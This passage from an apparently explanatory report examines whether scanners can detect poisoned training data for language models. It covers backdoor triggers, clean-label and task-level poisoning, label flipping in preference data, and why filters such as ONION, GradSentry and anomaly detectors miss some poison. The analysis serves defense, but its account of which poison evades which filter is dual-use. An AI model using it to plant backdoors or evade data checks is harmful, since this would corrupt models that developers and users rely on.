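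Shu and colleagues used the same training settings throughout the main experiments, so the study does not measure how much those settings matter, though they almost certainly matter to some extent. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model's weights, and another setting controls how many times the model goes through the data. A dataset might have a strong effect in one developer's training run and hardly any in another's. Malware can also behave differently on different machines, but a sandbox can usually run the same code that the victim would run. A hub that tested a dataset on one small model would learn only part of what the dataset could do to other models.

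Such a test is slow, but one training run tests all 52,000 examples together. Training and evaluating the smallest OPT model took about 6.5 hours on one graphics processor, or less than half a second per example. By comparison, Packj's sandbox took about 18 seconds per package. The largest OPT model took about 14 hours on two more powerful processors, and many current models are far larger. A hub would also need to repeat the test whenever a dataset changed.

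A bigger problem is knowing what to look for. In a software sandbox, opening a password file is suspicious whatever the attacker's plan. A model's output is just text, and Shu and colleagues could spot the attack in it because they knew which brand name to count. Someone without that knowledge could compare the model with one trained on clean data and look for words the suspect model used much more often. That might expose this attack, because the brand appears in answers to all sorts of requests. It would be much less likely to expose a behavior that appears only after a backdoor trigger, unless the test requests happened to include the trigger.

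Ordinary performance tests did not reveal the poisoning. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the poisoned OPT model with 1.3 billion weights scored 25.36% and the clean model 25.39%. Guessing on four-choice questions gives 25%, so these scores are little evidence of how well the attack preserves a model's abilities. But a developer who looked only at this score would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

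Even if the test revealed a planted behavior, it would not identify the examples responsible. A developer who already knew the behavior could search the data for it. Otherwise, the developer could remove part of the dataset, train again and see whether the behavior disappeared, but each attempt would need another training run. By contrast, a sandbox record can show which program opened a file, so an investigator knows where to look.

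### Is the difference only one of degree?

One could object that package scanners also have to infer intent from evidence that fits both benign and malicious code. IntelGuard does this with a language model, and language models can read ordinary text at least as easily as code. Perhaps a poison scanner just needs a model that reads each training example and judges what it is for.

LatticeFlow AI's *Data Poisoning* describes a dataset scanner that uses a language model to judge each example separately. It checks the request for things a genuine user would be unlikely to write, such as special tokens, unusual emoji, invisible characters and embedded instructions meant to override a model's normal behavior. It checks the answer for malicious code, dangerous advice, instructions for causing harm, commands to adopt another persona, and text unrelated to the request.

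In one of LatticeFlow's examples, a question about first aid for a stroke ends with a padlock emoji, and the answer advises against calling an ambulance. The test marks the example as poisoned because the emoji is out of place and the advice is dangerous. An ordinary malware scanner would detect neither problem. The objection is largely right for poison with signs like these, and reading text for meaning is a natural extension of what package scanners do.

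LatticeFlow also says its judge may miss an attack that replaces a correct answer with a wrong but plausible one and leaves no other sign. The test does not check facts, because a general-purpose model may lack the expertise to judge a company's specialized data. LatticeFlow recommends that human experts also review important datasets, particularly in fields such as medicine, law and finance.

The dinner-party example falls outside even that stated limitation, because its answer contains no false claim. The request is ordinary and the answer is harmless and relevant, so by LatticeFlow's published criteria the example should score 1.0, which means clean. LatticeFlow AI also describes a version of the test with a middle score of 0.5 for examples that need manual review. That score is for a suspicious request with a harmless answer, so it would not apply here.

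The test's overall result is the average score of all the examples. LatticeFlow describes a dataset with a score of 1.0 as "clean and safe to use for training", but the method can't support that claim because it may miss poison. The average also barely changes when poison is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 9 million examples were poisoned, and the judge caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones. The dataset would score about 0.9899, while an entirely clean one would score 0.99. The list of flagged examples would be more useful than the average, even though most of them would be false alarms.

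A better language model could reduce the false alarms and catch more factual errors, but it might not settle a case like the dinner party. When a package scanner finds an ambiguous function call, it can often use the rest of the package to trace what data the function receives and where the result goes. The dinner-party example has no further code to trace, so a scanner would need other evidence to determine whether someone planted it, such as the other examples in the dataset, the history of who contributed them, or the behavior of a model trained on them.

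## Can a scanner find backdoor triggers in text?

A backdoor trigger is the kind of data poison that most resembles malware. The dinner-party answer contained nothing an honest writer would avoid, but an attacker who wants a model to misbehave in response to a trigger usually has to repeat that trigger in the training examples. A program can search for repeated triggers, and it works best when the trigger is unusual.

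### How a model learns a trigger

Models learn triggers by repetition. If 100 training examples pair the same phrase with the same kind of answer, the phrase alone can make the model give that kind of answer, even in requests unlike any in the training data.

Examples without the trigger can also help the model learn the trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for a bird species and received a name that fell out of use long ago. When Michael then asked about other subjects, only 8.1% of the model's answers read as if written in the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples in which James or Alice made the same bird request and received a name still in use raised that share to 71.9%. The share stayed low for users with other names.

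Their explanation is that Michael and birds always occur together in the poisoned examples, so without clean examples for contrast, the model has no reason to connect the old-fashioned style with the name in particular. A developer who trains a test model on the suspicious examples alone might therefore see nothing odd and wrongly put them back in the dataset.

### Three signals a filter can use

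A word-frequency filter compares the suspect dataset with reference data known to be clean. It divides each word's count in the suspect dataset by its count in the reference data, then flags examples that contain words with a very high ratio. If the two datasets are the same size, most ordinary words have a ratio near 1. A strange word that occurs 100 times in the suspect dataset and once in the reference data has a ratio of 100.

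Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, the formula is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the language model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A meaningless word in the middle of a sentence gets a very low probability and raises the total. A filter named ONION uses this to find individual words. As *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains, it deletes each word in turn, recalculates the perplexity, and treats a large change as a sign of poison.

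The training loss measures how badly the model being trained predicts an example's answer. It is the average negative log-probability from the perplexity formula, taken over the answer's tokens only. An example with a wrong answer tends to have a high loss because the model gives that answer a low probability. A developer can sort the dataset by loss and remove the examples with the highest loss.

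### Rare strings

The easiest trigger to find is a string that rarely occurs in clean text, such as an invented word or a meaningless pair of letters. In a control test in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a word-frequency filter caught every example with such a trigger. Filtering of this kind is about as close as a data scanner comes to matching a malware signature, though the developer doesn't need to know the string in advance.

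Perplexity filters are less dependable. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION on models they had poisoned with rare tokens, using four question-answering datasets. ONION cut the attack success rate from 85% to 6% on one dataset but left it above 91% on the other three. It also removed useful words, so the models answered fewer ordinary questions correctly.

Ready-made text scanners did worse still in *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a study of models that generate both text and images. A classifier trained to recognize gibberish flagged only 4 to 6% of prompts with an inserted trigger word, apparently because one odd word doesn't make a normal sentence gibberish. It flagged 70% when the trigger consisted of lookalike characters, such as a letter from another alphabet that resembles an English one.

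Ordinary data also contains many rare strings, including product codes, usernames and typing errors. A filter can separate them from triggers by checking whether a word nearly always occurs with the same label. But *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that this works only for classification data, where every example has a label from a fixed list. Most instruction data has free-text answers, so the filter has no labels to count.

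### Ordinary phrases

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used the name "James Bond" as a trigger in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They trained models on about 5,000 examples of judging whether a text was positive or negative, or toxic or harmless. The 100 poisoned examples among them were negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labeled positive. A model with 3 billion weights then misjudged an average of 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned the name, across 13 tasks that were not in its training data. With 100 correctly labeled poisoned examples, the rate was still 55.6%.

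A name like "James Bond" is as weak a clue for a word-frequency filter as the restaurant chain in the dinner-party attack. If it occurs 50 times in the reference data and 150 times in the suspect data, its ratio is only 3, and many harmless words will have a ratio that high. Perplexity helps even less, since a film review that mentions James Bond is not surprising.

Wan and colleagues therefore tried removing examples with high loss. They trained a model on the poisoned data for two epochs (complete passes through the data), measured the loss on every example and removed the 6.3% with the highest loss. This removed half of the poison. By a rough calculation, they discarded about 320 examples, 50 of them poisoned, for a precision of around 16%. A model trained on the remaining data misclassified 35.2% of the test texts, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0%.

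That reduction is useful, but it depended on measuring the loss at the right time. With a model that had not yet trained on the data, the researchers would have had to discard 22.4% of the dataset to remove half of the poison. After six epochs, they would have had to discard 53.2%, which is worse than deleting examples at random. By then the model had learned the poisoned examples too, so their loss was low.

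Later research found that some poison has an unusually low loss, which complicates the idea further. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that models generally learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, and that most of the lowest-loss examples are poisoned. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes language models learning a backdoor faster than their normal task.

The kind of poison probably explains the disagreement. Wan and colleagues chose examples whose labels contradicted the text, which are hard to learn, while an obvious cue that is always followed by the same output is easy to learn. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect wouldn't know whether to remove the examples with the highest loss or the lowest. Even with the right choice, no fixed threshold cleanly separates poisoned examples from honest ones, because some honest examples are just as easy to learn.

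### Topics and dates

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) mentions earlier experiments in which the trigger was a reference to events after the model's release. A model with such a trigger could behave normally throughout testing and change its behavior later.

No single word has to repeat in this case. One hundred examples about an election could mention candidates, parties, polling stations or results, so the count of each word would rise only slightly. Perplexity would be normal as long as the sentences read normally. A word-frequency filter would also flag clean examples about recent events, because older reference data contains none of the new names.

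A filter could group examples by subject instead of counting words, which might reveal an unusually large group. It would still have to distinguish a trigger from a subject that people ask about a lot.

### Writing styles

The least visible triggers are features of a whole text, such as its grammar or style. Fendley and colleagues call these meta-triggers, to distinguish them from concrete triggers such as fixed phrases.

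In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) compared both types on four classification datasets, including movie reviews and tweets. They changed only the task instruction, and all the labels were correct. Rare tokens inserted into the instruction had an average attack success rate of about 23%, compared with 88% for an instruction in a Biblical style and 95% for a completely different but plausible instruction. In this experiment, the triggers that were harder to see also worked better.

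ONION lowered the success rate of the plausible instructions by only 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Xu and colleagues used it to clean requests to the finished model, but it would have the same difficulty with training data, because it looks for a word that doesn't fit and a well-written sentence has none. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a Biblical style still worked as a trigger more than 92% of the time on all four datasets after ONION had cleaned the requests.

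Text in some styles is more predictable to a language model than normal text. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), examples with one style trigger had a perplexity of 10.75, compared with 19.12 for clean examples. In the same paper, a perplexity filter could remove most examples that used inserted words or sentences as triggers instead.

Counting words may still work for a style with its own vocabulary. A hundred requests in Biblical English would probably contain many more uses of "thou" and "hath" than the reference data. A formal or polite style would be much harder to find this way because honest people use the same words.

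### A filter that examines training updates

GradSentry, a filter from Zhao and colleagues, has produced the best recent results. It examines each example's gradient rather than looking for unusual words. The gradient is the change that training on the example would make to the model's weights, and GradSentry checks whether this change is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many.

To do this, GradSentry takes the gradient of the model's last layer and calculates its 16 largest singular values, which give the strength of the change in separate directions. It scales them so that they add up to 1 and combines the results, *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>16</sub>, into an entropy score:

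$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j$$

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. According to the researchers, training on a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while training on a poisoned one must also link the trigger to the behavior, which spreads the change over more directions.

In tests on Llama-2-7B with four datasets and four types of trigger, including a Biblical style, the filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations. Models trained on the remaining data never showed the planted behavior. The filter takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so it could scan 52,000 examples in less than 45 minutes.

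But every attack in the test had the same planted output, an invitation to click on a malicious link. A scanner that searched the answers for that sentence would have found it too. The gradient may mostly reflect this strange ending, in which case the filter could do much worse on poison whose answers look normal. The results do show that the trigger's style didn't hide the poison when the answer was this conspicuous.

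The false alarm rate also varied. The published scores imply that GradSentry flagged about 9% of the clean examples in the WebQA dataset but almost none in FreebaseQA. An older gradient filter, GraCeFul, raised practically no false alarms on WebQA but missed about 11% of the poison.

GradSentry works less well when poison is rare. It normally sets its threshold by finding the gap between a large group of low scores and a second group of high ones. When too few examples are poisoned to form a visible second group, it uses a fixed threshold instead. Its average F1 score was 82% when poison made up 5% of the data or less, compared with 99% when poison made up more than half. The lowest share tested was 1%, and an attacker may need far less.

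### How few examples are enough

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage of data that is poisoned. Researchers used to describe attacks by that percentage, which suggested that large datasets were safer. The team trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

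They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

This makes scanning harder because precision falls as the dataset grows. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the training set would have held roughly 155 million documents. A filter with a false-positive rate of 5% would flag nearly 8 million clean documents. At 0.001%, the ceiling that Vu and colleagues proposed for PyPI, it would flag about 1,550, which a small team could review by hand.

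But a filter might not have to find all the poison. Since 100 poisoned documents were too few for this attack to work, removing 150 of the 250 could have stopped it. An attacker could respond by planting more documents, but that would also give a filter more repetitions to count.

The study measured how much poison an attack needs but didn't test whether a filter would have found it. The poisoned documents contained hundreds of random tokens, so a perplexity or quality filter would probably have caught many of them. Later fine-tuning removed the backdoors planted in this first stage of training. Other behaviors may take more poisoned examples to plant, or may last longer.

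### When the trigger is not in the data

All of these filters assume that the trigger appears somewhere in the dataset. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that it doesn't have to. The method was meant as a defense, to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data. The researchers chose a secret prompt and response, then used a computer search to produce different texts that would change a model's weights in nearly the same way as training on the secret pair.

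The poisoned texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. Neither the secret prompt nor the secret response was in the data, but models trained on it gave the response to the prompt far more often than chance could explain. Even a developer who knew the exact wording of both would have found nothing by searching for them.

In this experiment, hiding the trigger made the rest of the poison easy to spot. The search had produced strings of unrelated words and word fragments, and a standard program for rating text quality marked them all as low quality. Developers who train on web text often remove low-quality pages anyway, so they might have removed this poison without knowing it was there. Bouaziz and colleagues warn that later versions could be harder to notice.

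### What false alarms cost

Suppose a dataset has 52,000 examples, of which 100 are poisoned, and a filter catches all 100 but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It flags 2,595 clean examples, so its precision is 100 out of 2,695, or 3.7%.

At the same false-positive rate, npm would block nearly 1,500 legitimate packages a day, which no registry could accept. But someone training a model can discard all 2,695 flagged examples and keep about 95% of the dataset.

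Models can often tolerate losing much more of their training data. CUBE, a filter that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison, removed about 44% of the clean examples from a reading-comprehension dataset, judging by its published scores, yet the model's accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 70.9%. Wan and colleagues saw a similar drop after removing just 6.3% of their data. The models and tests were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but high-loss examples are the ones a model has not yet learned, and they may include some of those it most needs.

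The average accuracy can also hide the loss of rare but useful examples, which filters flag because they are unusual. If the dataset included 500 examples in Welsh and the filter's language model knew little Welsh, a perplexity filter might flag all of them. They would be less than 1% of the data, and an English test would show no decline, but the finished model could be much worse at Welsh. The same could happen with medical terms, old spellings or an uncommon programming language.

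Reviewing the flagged examples by hand would keep the Welsh ones from being discarded, but at a minute each, the 2,695 examples would take about 45 hours. The work would go quickly if the trigger were an invented word, because the reviewer would see the same word 100 times. If the trigger were a polite style or an ordinary name, the reviewer might well approve the poisoned examples too.

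## Can a scanner find poison that has no trigger and no wrong answer?

Filters for backdoor triggers look for something strange in a request or its answer. Some poison has nothing strange in either, like the dinner-party answer that promoted a restaurant chain. Researchers first studied this kind of poison in images, where correct labels are easier to define.

### Correct labels on poisoned pictures

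In a simple backdoor attack on an image classifier, the attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to pictures of various things and labels them all "bird". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that checking the labels can expose this. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean pictures, then measured its loss on 50,000 others, including 100 poisoned ones. The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, and anyone who looked at those could see that the labels were wrong. A random 300 would have included fewer than one on average.

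A year earlier, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) had described and named clean-label attacks, which don't leave this clue. In one experiment, they altered a picture of a dog too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the classifier represented it much like one particular picture of a fish. After training on the altered picture with its correct label, "dog", the classifier mistook that fish for a dog. One poisoned picture among about 1,800 was enough in all 1,099 trials, some of which swapped the roles of dog and fish. Accuracy on the test pictures fell by only 0.2% on average.

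The success rate was perfect partly because the researchers retrained only the last layer of the network, which had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures and so could fit every example exactly. When they trained the whole network, they used 50 poisoned pictures and succeeded at most 60% of the time. Later methods did better, and Goldblum and colleagues describe one that worked on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service.

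Turner and colleagues then made backdoor attacks work with correct labels. Adding the pattern to correctly labeled birds had little effect, because the classifier could already recognize a bird without relying on the pattern. The attack succeeded when the researchers also made the birds slightly harder to recognize.

Checking the labels can't expose such poison, because they are correct. The harm comes from how the network represents the picture, which a person can't see by looking at it. The altered pixels still differ from those of an untouched photograph, so a program could in theory detect them. With text, an attacker may not need a hidden alteration.

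### What counts as correct in a written answer

Unlike a picture of a dog, which has one right label, a request for a poem has many acceptable answers, and an attacker can choose the ones that favor a brand, a country or an opinion.

A slant of this kind is not an error, so a fact-checker may have nothing to correct. A news headline, for example, can change how readers understand a fact without changing the fact. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of language models with different headlines for the same news. In all four, the wording shifted the models' judgments of how misleading and how serious the news was.

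Honest data contains slants too. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) examined how four ordinary models summarized interviews and product reviews. Most changed the framing, for example from neutral to positive, in about 15% of summaries, and one did so in 34.5%. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 honest summaries, 15% of them slanted, and 10 poisoned ones. A scanner that caught every slant would flag all 10 poisoned summaries along with 150 honest ones, so only about 6% of the flagged summaries would be poisoned.

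Even a question with a single right answer can carry poison if the answer includes an explanation. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) studied datasets that teach models to reason step by step. They altered only the reasoning, not the questions or the correct final answers. Ten poisoned chemistry examples, 1% of the training data, made a model with 14 billion weights recommend a particular VPN (a service that hides a user's internet traffic) in 69% of its answers about online privacy. A program that checked only the final answers would have passed all ten examples.

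Chaudhari and colleagues tried two filters on 100 poisoned and 100 clean examples. The first was a perplexity threshold that caught 15% of the poison but flagged 18% of the clean examples, which is worse than choosing at random. The second had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how consistent the reasoning was. It caught 4% of the poison at a false-positive rate of 2%. At a false-positive rate of 14%, it caught 41% of a crude version of the poison and 18% of a smoother one. Gemini did better when the poison concerned a subject unrelated to the question, presumably because the reasoning then contained something out of place.

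### Poison aimed at one task

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) measured how well this sort of poison works across many models. They call it task-level poisoning because the planted behavior appears whenever the model performs a certain task, without a special phrase. In the main experiment, the task was to write a poem from a title, and the poison was meant to make the model mention a particular year, animal, place or person, or any member of a category such as countries in Central America.

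The researchers added 10 poisoned poems to 1,000 clean examples of 20 other tasks and trained 12 open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion weights. They tried 16 versions of the attack on each model. The success rate averaged 38.8%, but the most effective version for each model exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12. Those best rates ranged from 57.1% for Mistral-7B to 91.5% for Qwen-3-8B. In other tasks, the planted content appeared in 0.47% of answers on average, though one combination of model and attack reached 6.6%.

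Poisoning barely changed the models' scores on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Sun and colleagues compared the original models with poisoned versions and found an average difference of 1.0 percentage point, with 16 of the 36 scores higher after poisoning. This is unsurprising, since none of the tests involves writing a poem. A tester who did request one would probably see nothing wrong with a poem about Guatemala. To notice the habit, the tester would have to read several poems by the same model on unrelated subjects.

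Training on a poisoned dataset can improve a model's scores. Training on the data from *Thought-Transfer* raised the model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 78.0% to 88.2%. The comparison is with the model before this training, so the gain probably came from the 99% of the data that was clean. A developer deciding whether to use the dataset would see only the better score.

The poison's success also depends on how the developer trains the model. The high success rates in *PoisonForge* came from LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. When Sun and colleagues trained all the weights of three models instead, average success fell from 43.1% to 4.7%. They suggest that full training dilutes the poison, but they also used a learning rate ten times lower, which may explain some of the difference. Full training is not a reliable defense, however. In *Cascading Adversarial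 Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), all of a model's weights were trained on data that included children's poems set in the United States. The model then set 76% of its own poems there, though the requests did not suggest a location.

### Would a reviewer notice?

Sun and colleagues call their poisoned examples "indistinguishable" from benign ones because they contain no trigger, but this is more an assumption than a finding. A language model rated how naturally each poem used the planted content, which is weak evidence of whether a careful person would become suspicious. The researchers left the evaluation of defenses to future work.

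Some of the poison would have been easy for a reviewer to notice. When it promoted one particular word, such as "GUATEMALA", the training poems printed that word in capitals, and the most successful versions of the attack used it five times in each poem. Poison with a single mention was less conspicuous but also less effective. Its average success rate for a fixed word was 26.0%, compared with 57.7% for five mentions.

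The poisoned poems were also the only poems in the dataset. Anyone who sorted the examples by task would have found ten poems that all mentioned the same place. The poisoned poems would be much harder to spot among thousands of clean ones, but the clean ones might weaken the attack by teaching the model to write about other things. *PoisonForge* does not test this, since its clean data never includes the task under attack.

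### Why anomaly detectors find so little

A text anomaly detector looks for examples that differ from most of the others, so the user doesn't have to specify what is wrong with them. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) gives spam in a collection of emails and abuse in a collection of movie reviews as typical targets. The npm tool EMPHunter applies the same idea to install scripts, and it often succeeds because malicious scripts tend to stand out.

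Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three such detectors on poison meant to make a model reveal other people's training data. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics dataset. They ran each detector on the requests alone, the answers alone and both together, and set it to flag the most unusual 2%. They also used a language model to judge whether each example was relevant, safe and suitable for training. The table shows the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

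| Detector | Requests | Answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | not tested | not tested | 0.024 |

Five of the nine detector configurations found no poison. Of the examples the judge flagged, 1.7% were poisoned. That is slightly worse than flagging at random, since about 2% of all the examples were poisoned.

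The way SIK works helps explain these results. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Anomaly Detection with Simplified Isolation Kernel*, describe how it first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The numbers work like coordinates, so texts with similar meanings become points that lie close together. SIK then picks a random sample of the points and draws a sphere around each one, just large enough to reach its nearest neighbor in the sample. It repeats this *t* times with different samples and gives each text *x* the score

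$$S(x)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\phi_i(x)$$

where *φ<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is 1 if the text lies outside all the spheres in round *i* and 0 otherwise. A text that resembles nothing else in the dataset scores close to 1. An ordinary math problem among thousands of others usually lies inside a sphere, so it scores close to 0 even if an attacker planted it.

Of the other two detectors, CVDD learns several themes from normal text and measures how far a new text is from them, while DATE trains a model to detect replaced words and measures how uncertain that model is about each text. Neither has much to detect in a normal math problem. Furukawa and Oprea set each detector to always flag 2% of the examples, so a detector that missed the poison flagged unusual but clean examples instead.

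CVDD had the best result, catching 38.8% of the poisoned answers with a precision of 36.9%, far better than chance. The poisoned answers were math problems, whereas clean answers in such a dataset are normally solutions, and CVDD probably detected this difference. A reviewer who noticed it could have searched for answers that posed a problem without solving it, and might have found most of the poison.

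Furukawa and Oprea also discarded a useful clue when they removed duplicate texts before running the detectors. The 100 poisoned examples covered only five topics, with 20 examples on each, and the requests on each topic appear to have been identical, so removing duplicates would have left only five poisoned requests. The published scores fit this explanation. DATE had a recall of 40% and a precision of 2% on requests, as it would if it had flagged about 100 requests, including two of the five poisoned ones. A simple list of repeated requests might have exposed all five. SIK would not treat a cluster of similar examples as suspicious, because it ignores how closely texts are packed inside its spheres.

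### Counting what repeats

The poison in these studies works by repetition, which leaves a statistical trace. Ten poems that each mention Guatemala five times add 50 mentions to a dataset of about 1,000 examples. Someone who searched for the word would find all ten poems in seconds. Sun and colleagues measured the success of their attack in a similar way, by searching the finished models' output for the planted words.

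They could do this because they had chosen the words. A developer who doesn't know the words has to check every possibility. Suppose a program compares the frequency of 20,000 words with reference data, and 1% of the words are unusually common for innocent reasons. It would report 200 innocent words along with the planted one. Since the poison may affect only one task, the program might need to count words separately for each of 20 tasks, which at the same rate would produce 4,000 innocent results.

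Counting words may not be enough either, because the pattern can be a category of words rather than a single word. In one version of the *PoisonForge* attack, the ten poisoned poems contained seven different years. The models learned to mention years in general, using an average of 39 different ones, most of which were not in those poems. A count of all years in the training poems would look odd even if a count of "1997" looked normal, but a developer would need a reason to count years rather than animals, colors or weather references.

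Some slants have no fixed vocabulary. In another experiment from *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, a model learned to recommend a meat dish whenever it summarized reviews of a recipe. One summary could suggest roast chicken and another bacon. A reviewer who already suspected the pattern, or a language model told to look for meat, would find it easily. Without that hint, the poisoned summaries might just seem helpful.

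The same study tried several general-purpose checks on poisoned examples that advertised a made-up company. A toxicity detector found nothing offensive in either the poisoned answers or clean ones. A language model that rated each example for bias of any kind gave the poisoned examples low scores, similar to those of clean examples. The poisoned answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean ones, so a filter that removed surprising text would have kept them. However, the same model wrote the poisoned answers and measured their perplexity, and models usually assign low perplexity to their own writing. The gap might have been smaller if a different model had measured it.

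Malware scanners can start from a list of sensitive actions, but no comparable list exists for text. An attacker might want to promote any company, place or opinion, and nearly all of them also appear in honest writing.

The paper on the meat experiment suggests writing rules for each task instead of guessing the attacker's aim. A summary of product reviews, for example, could be forbidden to recommend other products, and code could be limited to an approved list of libraries. A language model would check every example against the rules for its task, and a person would review the ones it flagged. The paper does not test this, but it could work for narrow tasks. A rule that recipe summaries may contain only what the reviewers wrote would exclude the meat suggestions, even if nobody had anticipated them. It is hard to think of a rule for poems that would exclude Guatemala without also excluding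 many honest poems about places.

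## Can a scanner find biased labels in preference data?

The poisoned poems contained the word "Guatemala", so anyone who suspected that word could search for it. But a biased preference label adds no words to a dataset, because the attacker changes only which of two answers is marked as better.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, call label flipping arguably the most realistic attack on preference data. It requires only a dishonest annotator, who compares answers but cannot edit the texts.

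### A single bit

A preference label is one bit that records which of two answers is better. Suppose a user asks for dinner party ideas, and one answer is a murder mystery evening while the other is a McDonald's-themed party. Both answers are harmless, and honest raters could prefer either one.

If an attacker reverses the label, the request and both answers stay the same. A word-frequency filter, a perplexity filter or a toxicity detector would give the same result before and after the change, because each examines only the text. The label also looks normal by itself, since it has only two possible values and honest raters use both. To detect the change, a scanner would need its own way to judge which answer is better.

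### How a label acts on a model

Preference training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the results of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b*:

$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the request, and the reward *r*(*x*, *a*) is a number for how well answer *a* responds to *x*. The symbol ≻ means "preferred to", and the logistic function *σ* turns the difference between the two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b*. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If *a* is ahead by 1.7, it is about 85%, so under the formula an honest rater still chooses *b* about 15% of the time.

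A developer can train a reward model to estimate *r* from the labels, or can skip that step with direct preference optimization (DPO). For a dataset of *N* pairs, the DPO loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\left(w_i\,\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i\mid x_i)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(b_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b_i\mid x_i)}\right]\right)$$

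Pair *i* has a request *x<sub>i</sub>* and two answers, *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>*. The label *w<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if *a<sub>i</sub>* is marked as better and −1 if *b<sub>i</sub>* is. The model being trained has weights *θ* and gives an answer the probability *π<sub>θ</sub>*. The reference model, usually a copy of that model from before this training, gives it the probability *π*<sub>ref</sub>. The positive number *β* controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference model.

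The part in square brackets measures how much training has favored *a<sub>i</sub>* over *b<sub>i</sub>*. When *w<sub>i</sub>* is 1, training lowers the loss by making this number larger. If an attacker changes *w<sub>i</sub>* to −1, training on the same pair makes the number smaller instead.

A wrong label can push a model harder during training than a right one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that the strength of the push is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model currently gives to the label. If the model is 90% sure of the better answer, a correct label pushes with a strength of 0.1 and a flipped one with a strength of 0.9. The push from a flipped label weakens as the model gives that label more probability, and correct labels on similar pairs counteract it.

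The flipped label in this example also has a much higher loss, 2.3 compared with 0.1. A developer who sorted the pairs by loss would find it near the top, along with every honest label that went against the majority view.

### Honest disagreement as cover

Suppose two honest raters each choose the better answer 85% of the time, independently. They give the same label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 74.5% of answer pairs (0.85² + 0.15²). They disagree on roughly a quarter of pairs.

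Djuhera and colleagues used a judging model that disagreed with 20 to 30% of the labels in most of the datasets they examined. A scanner would probably use a similar model, so 25% is a reasonable rate to assume in an example, though this rate doesn't measure how often people disagree with each other.

Suppose an attacker flips 100 labels in a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs. A checker labels every pair again and flags each original label that differs from its own. If it catches all 100 flips but also flags 25% of the 9,900 unflipped labels, it produces 2,475 false positives. Its precision is 100 out of 2,575, or 3.9%.

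Even that is generous, because a checker that disagrees with a quarter of honest labels would probably also agree with about a quarter of the flipped ones. It would then catch 75 flips, with a precision of 2.9%. Flagging labels at random would give 1%, so the checker provides some evidence, but not much.

Experts can usually settle whether a flagged package is malicious by examining what its code does, but a reviewer of a flagged preference pair can only add another opinion about which answer is better.

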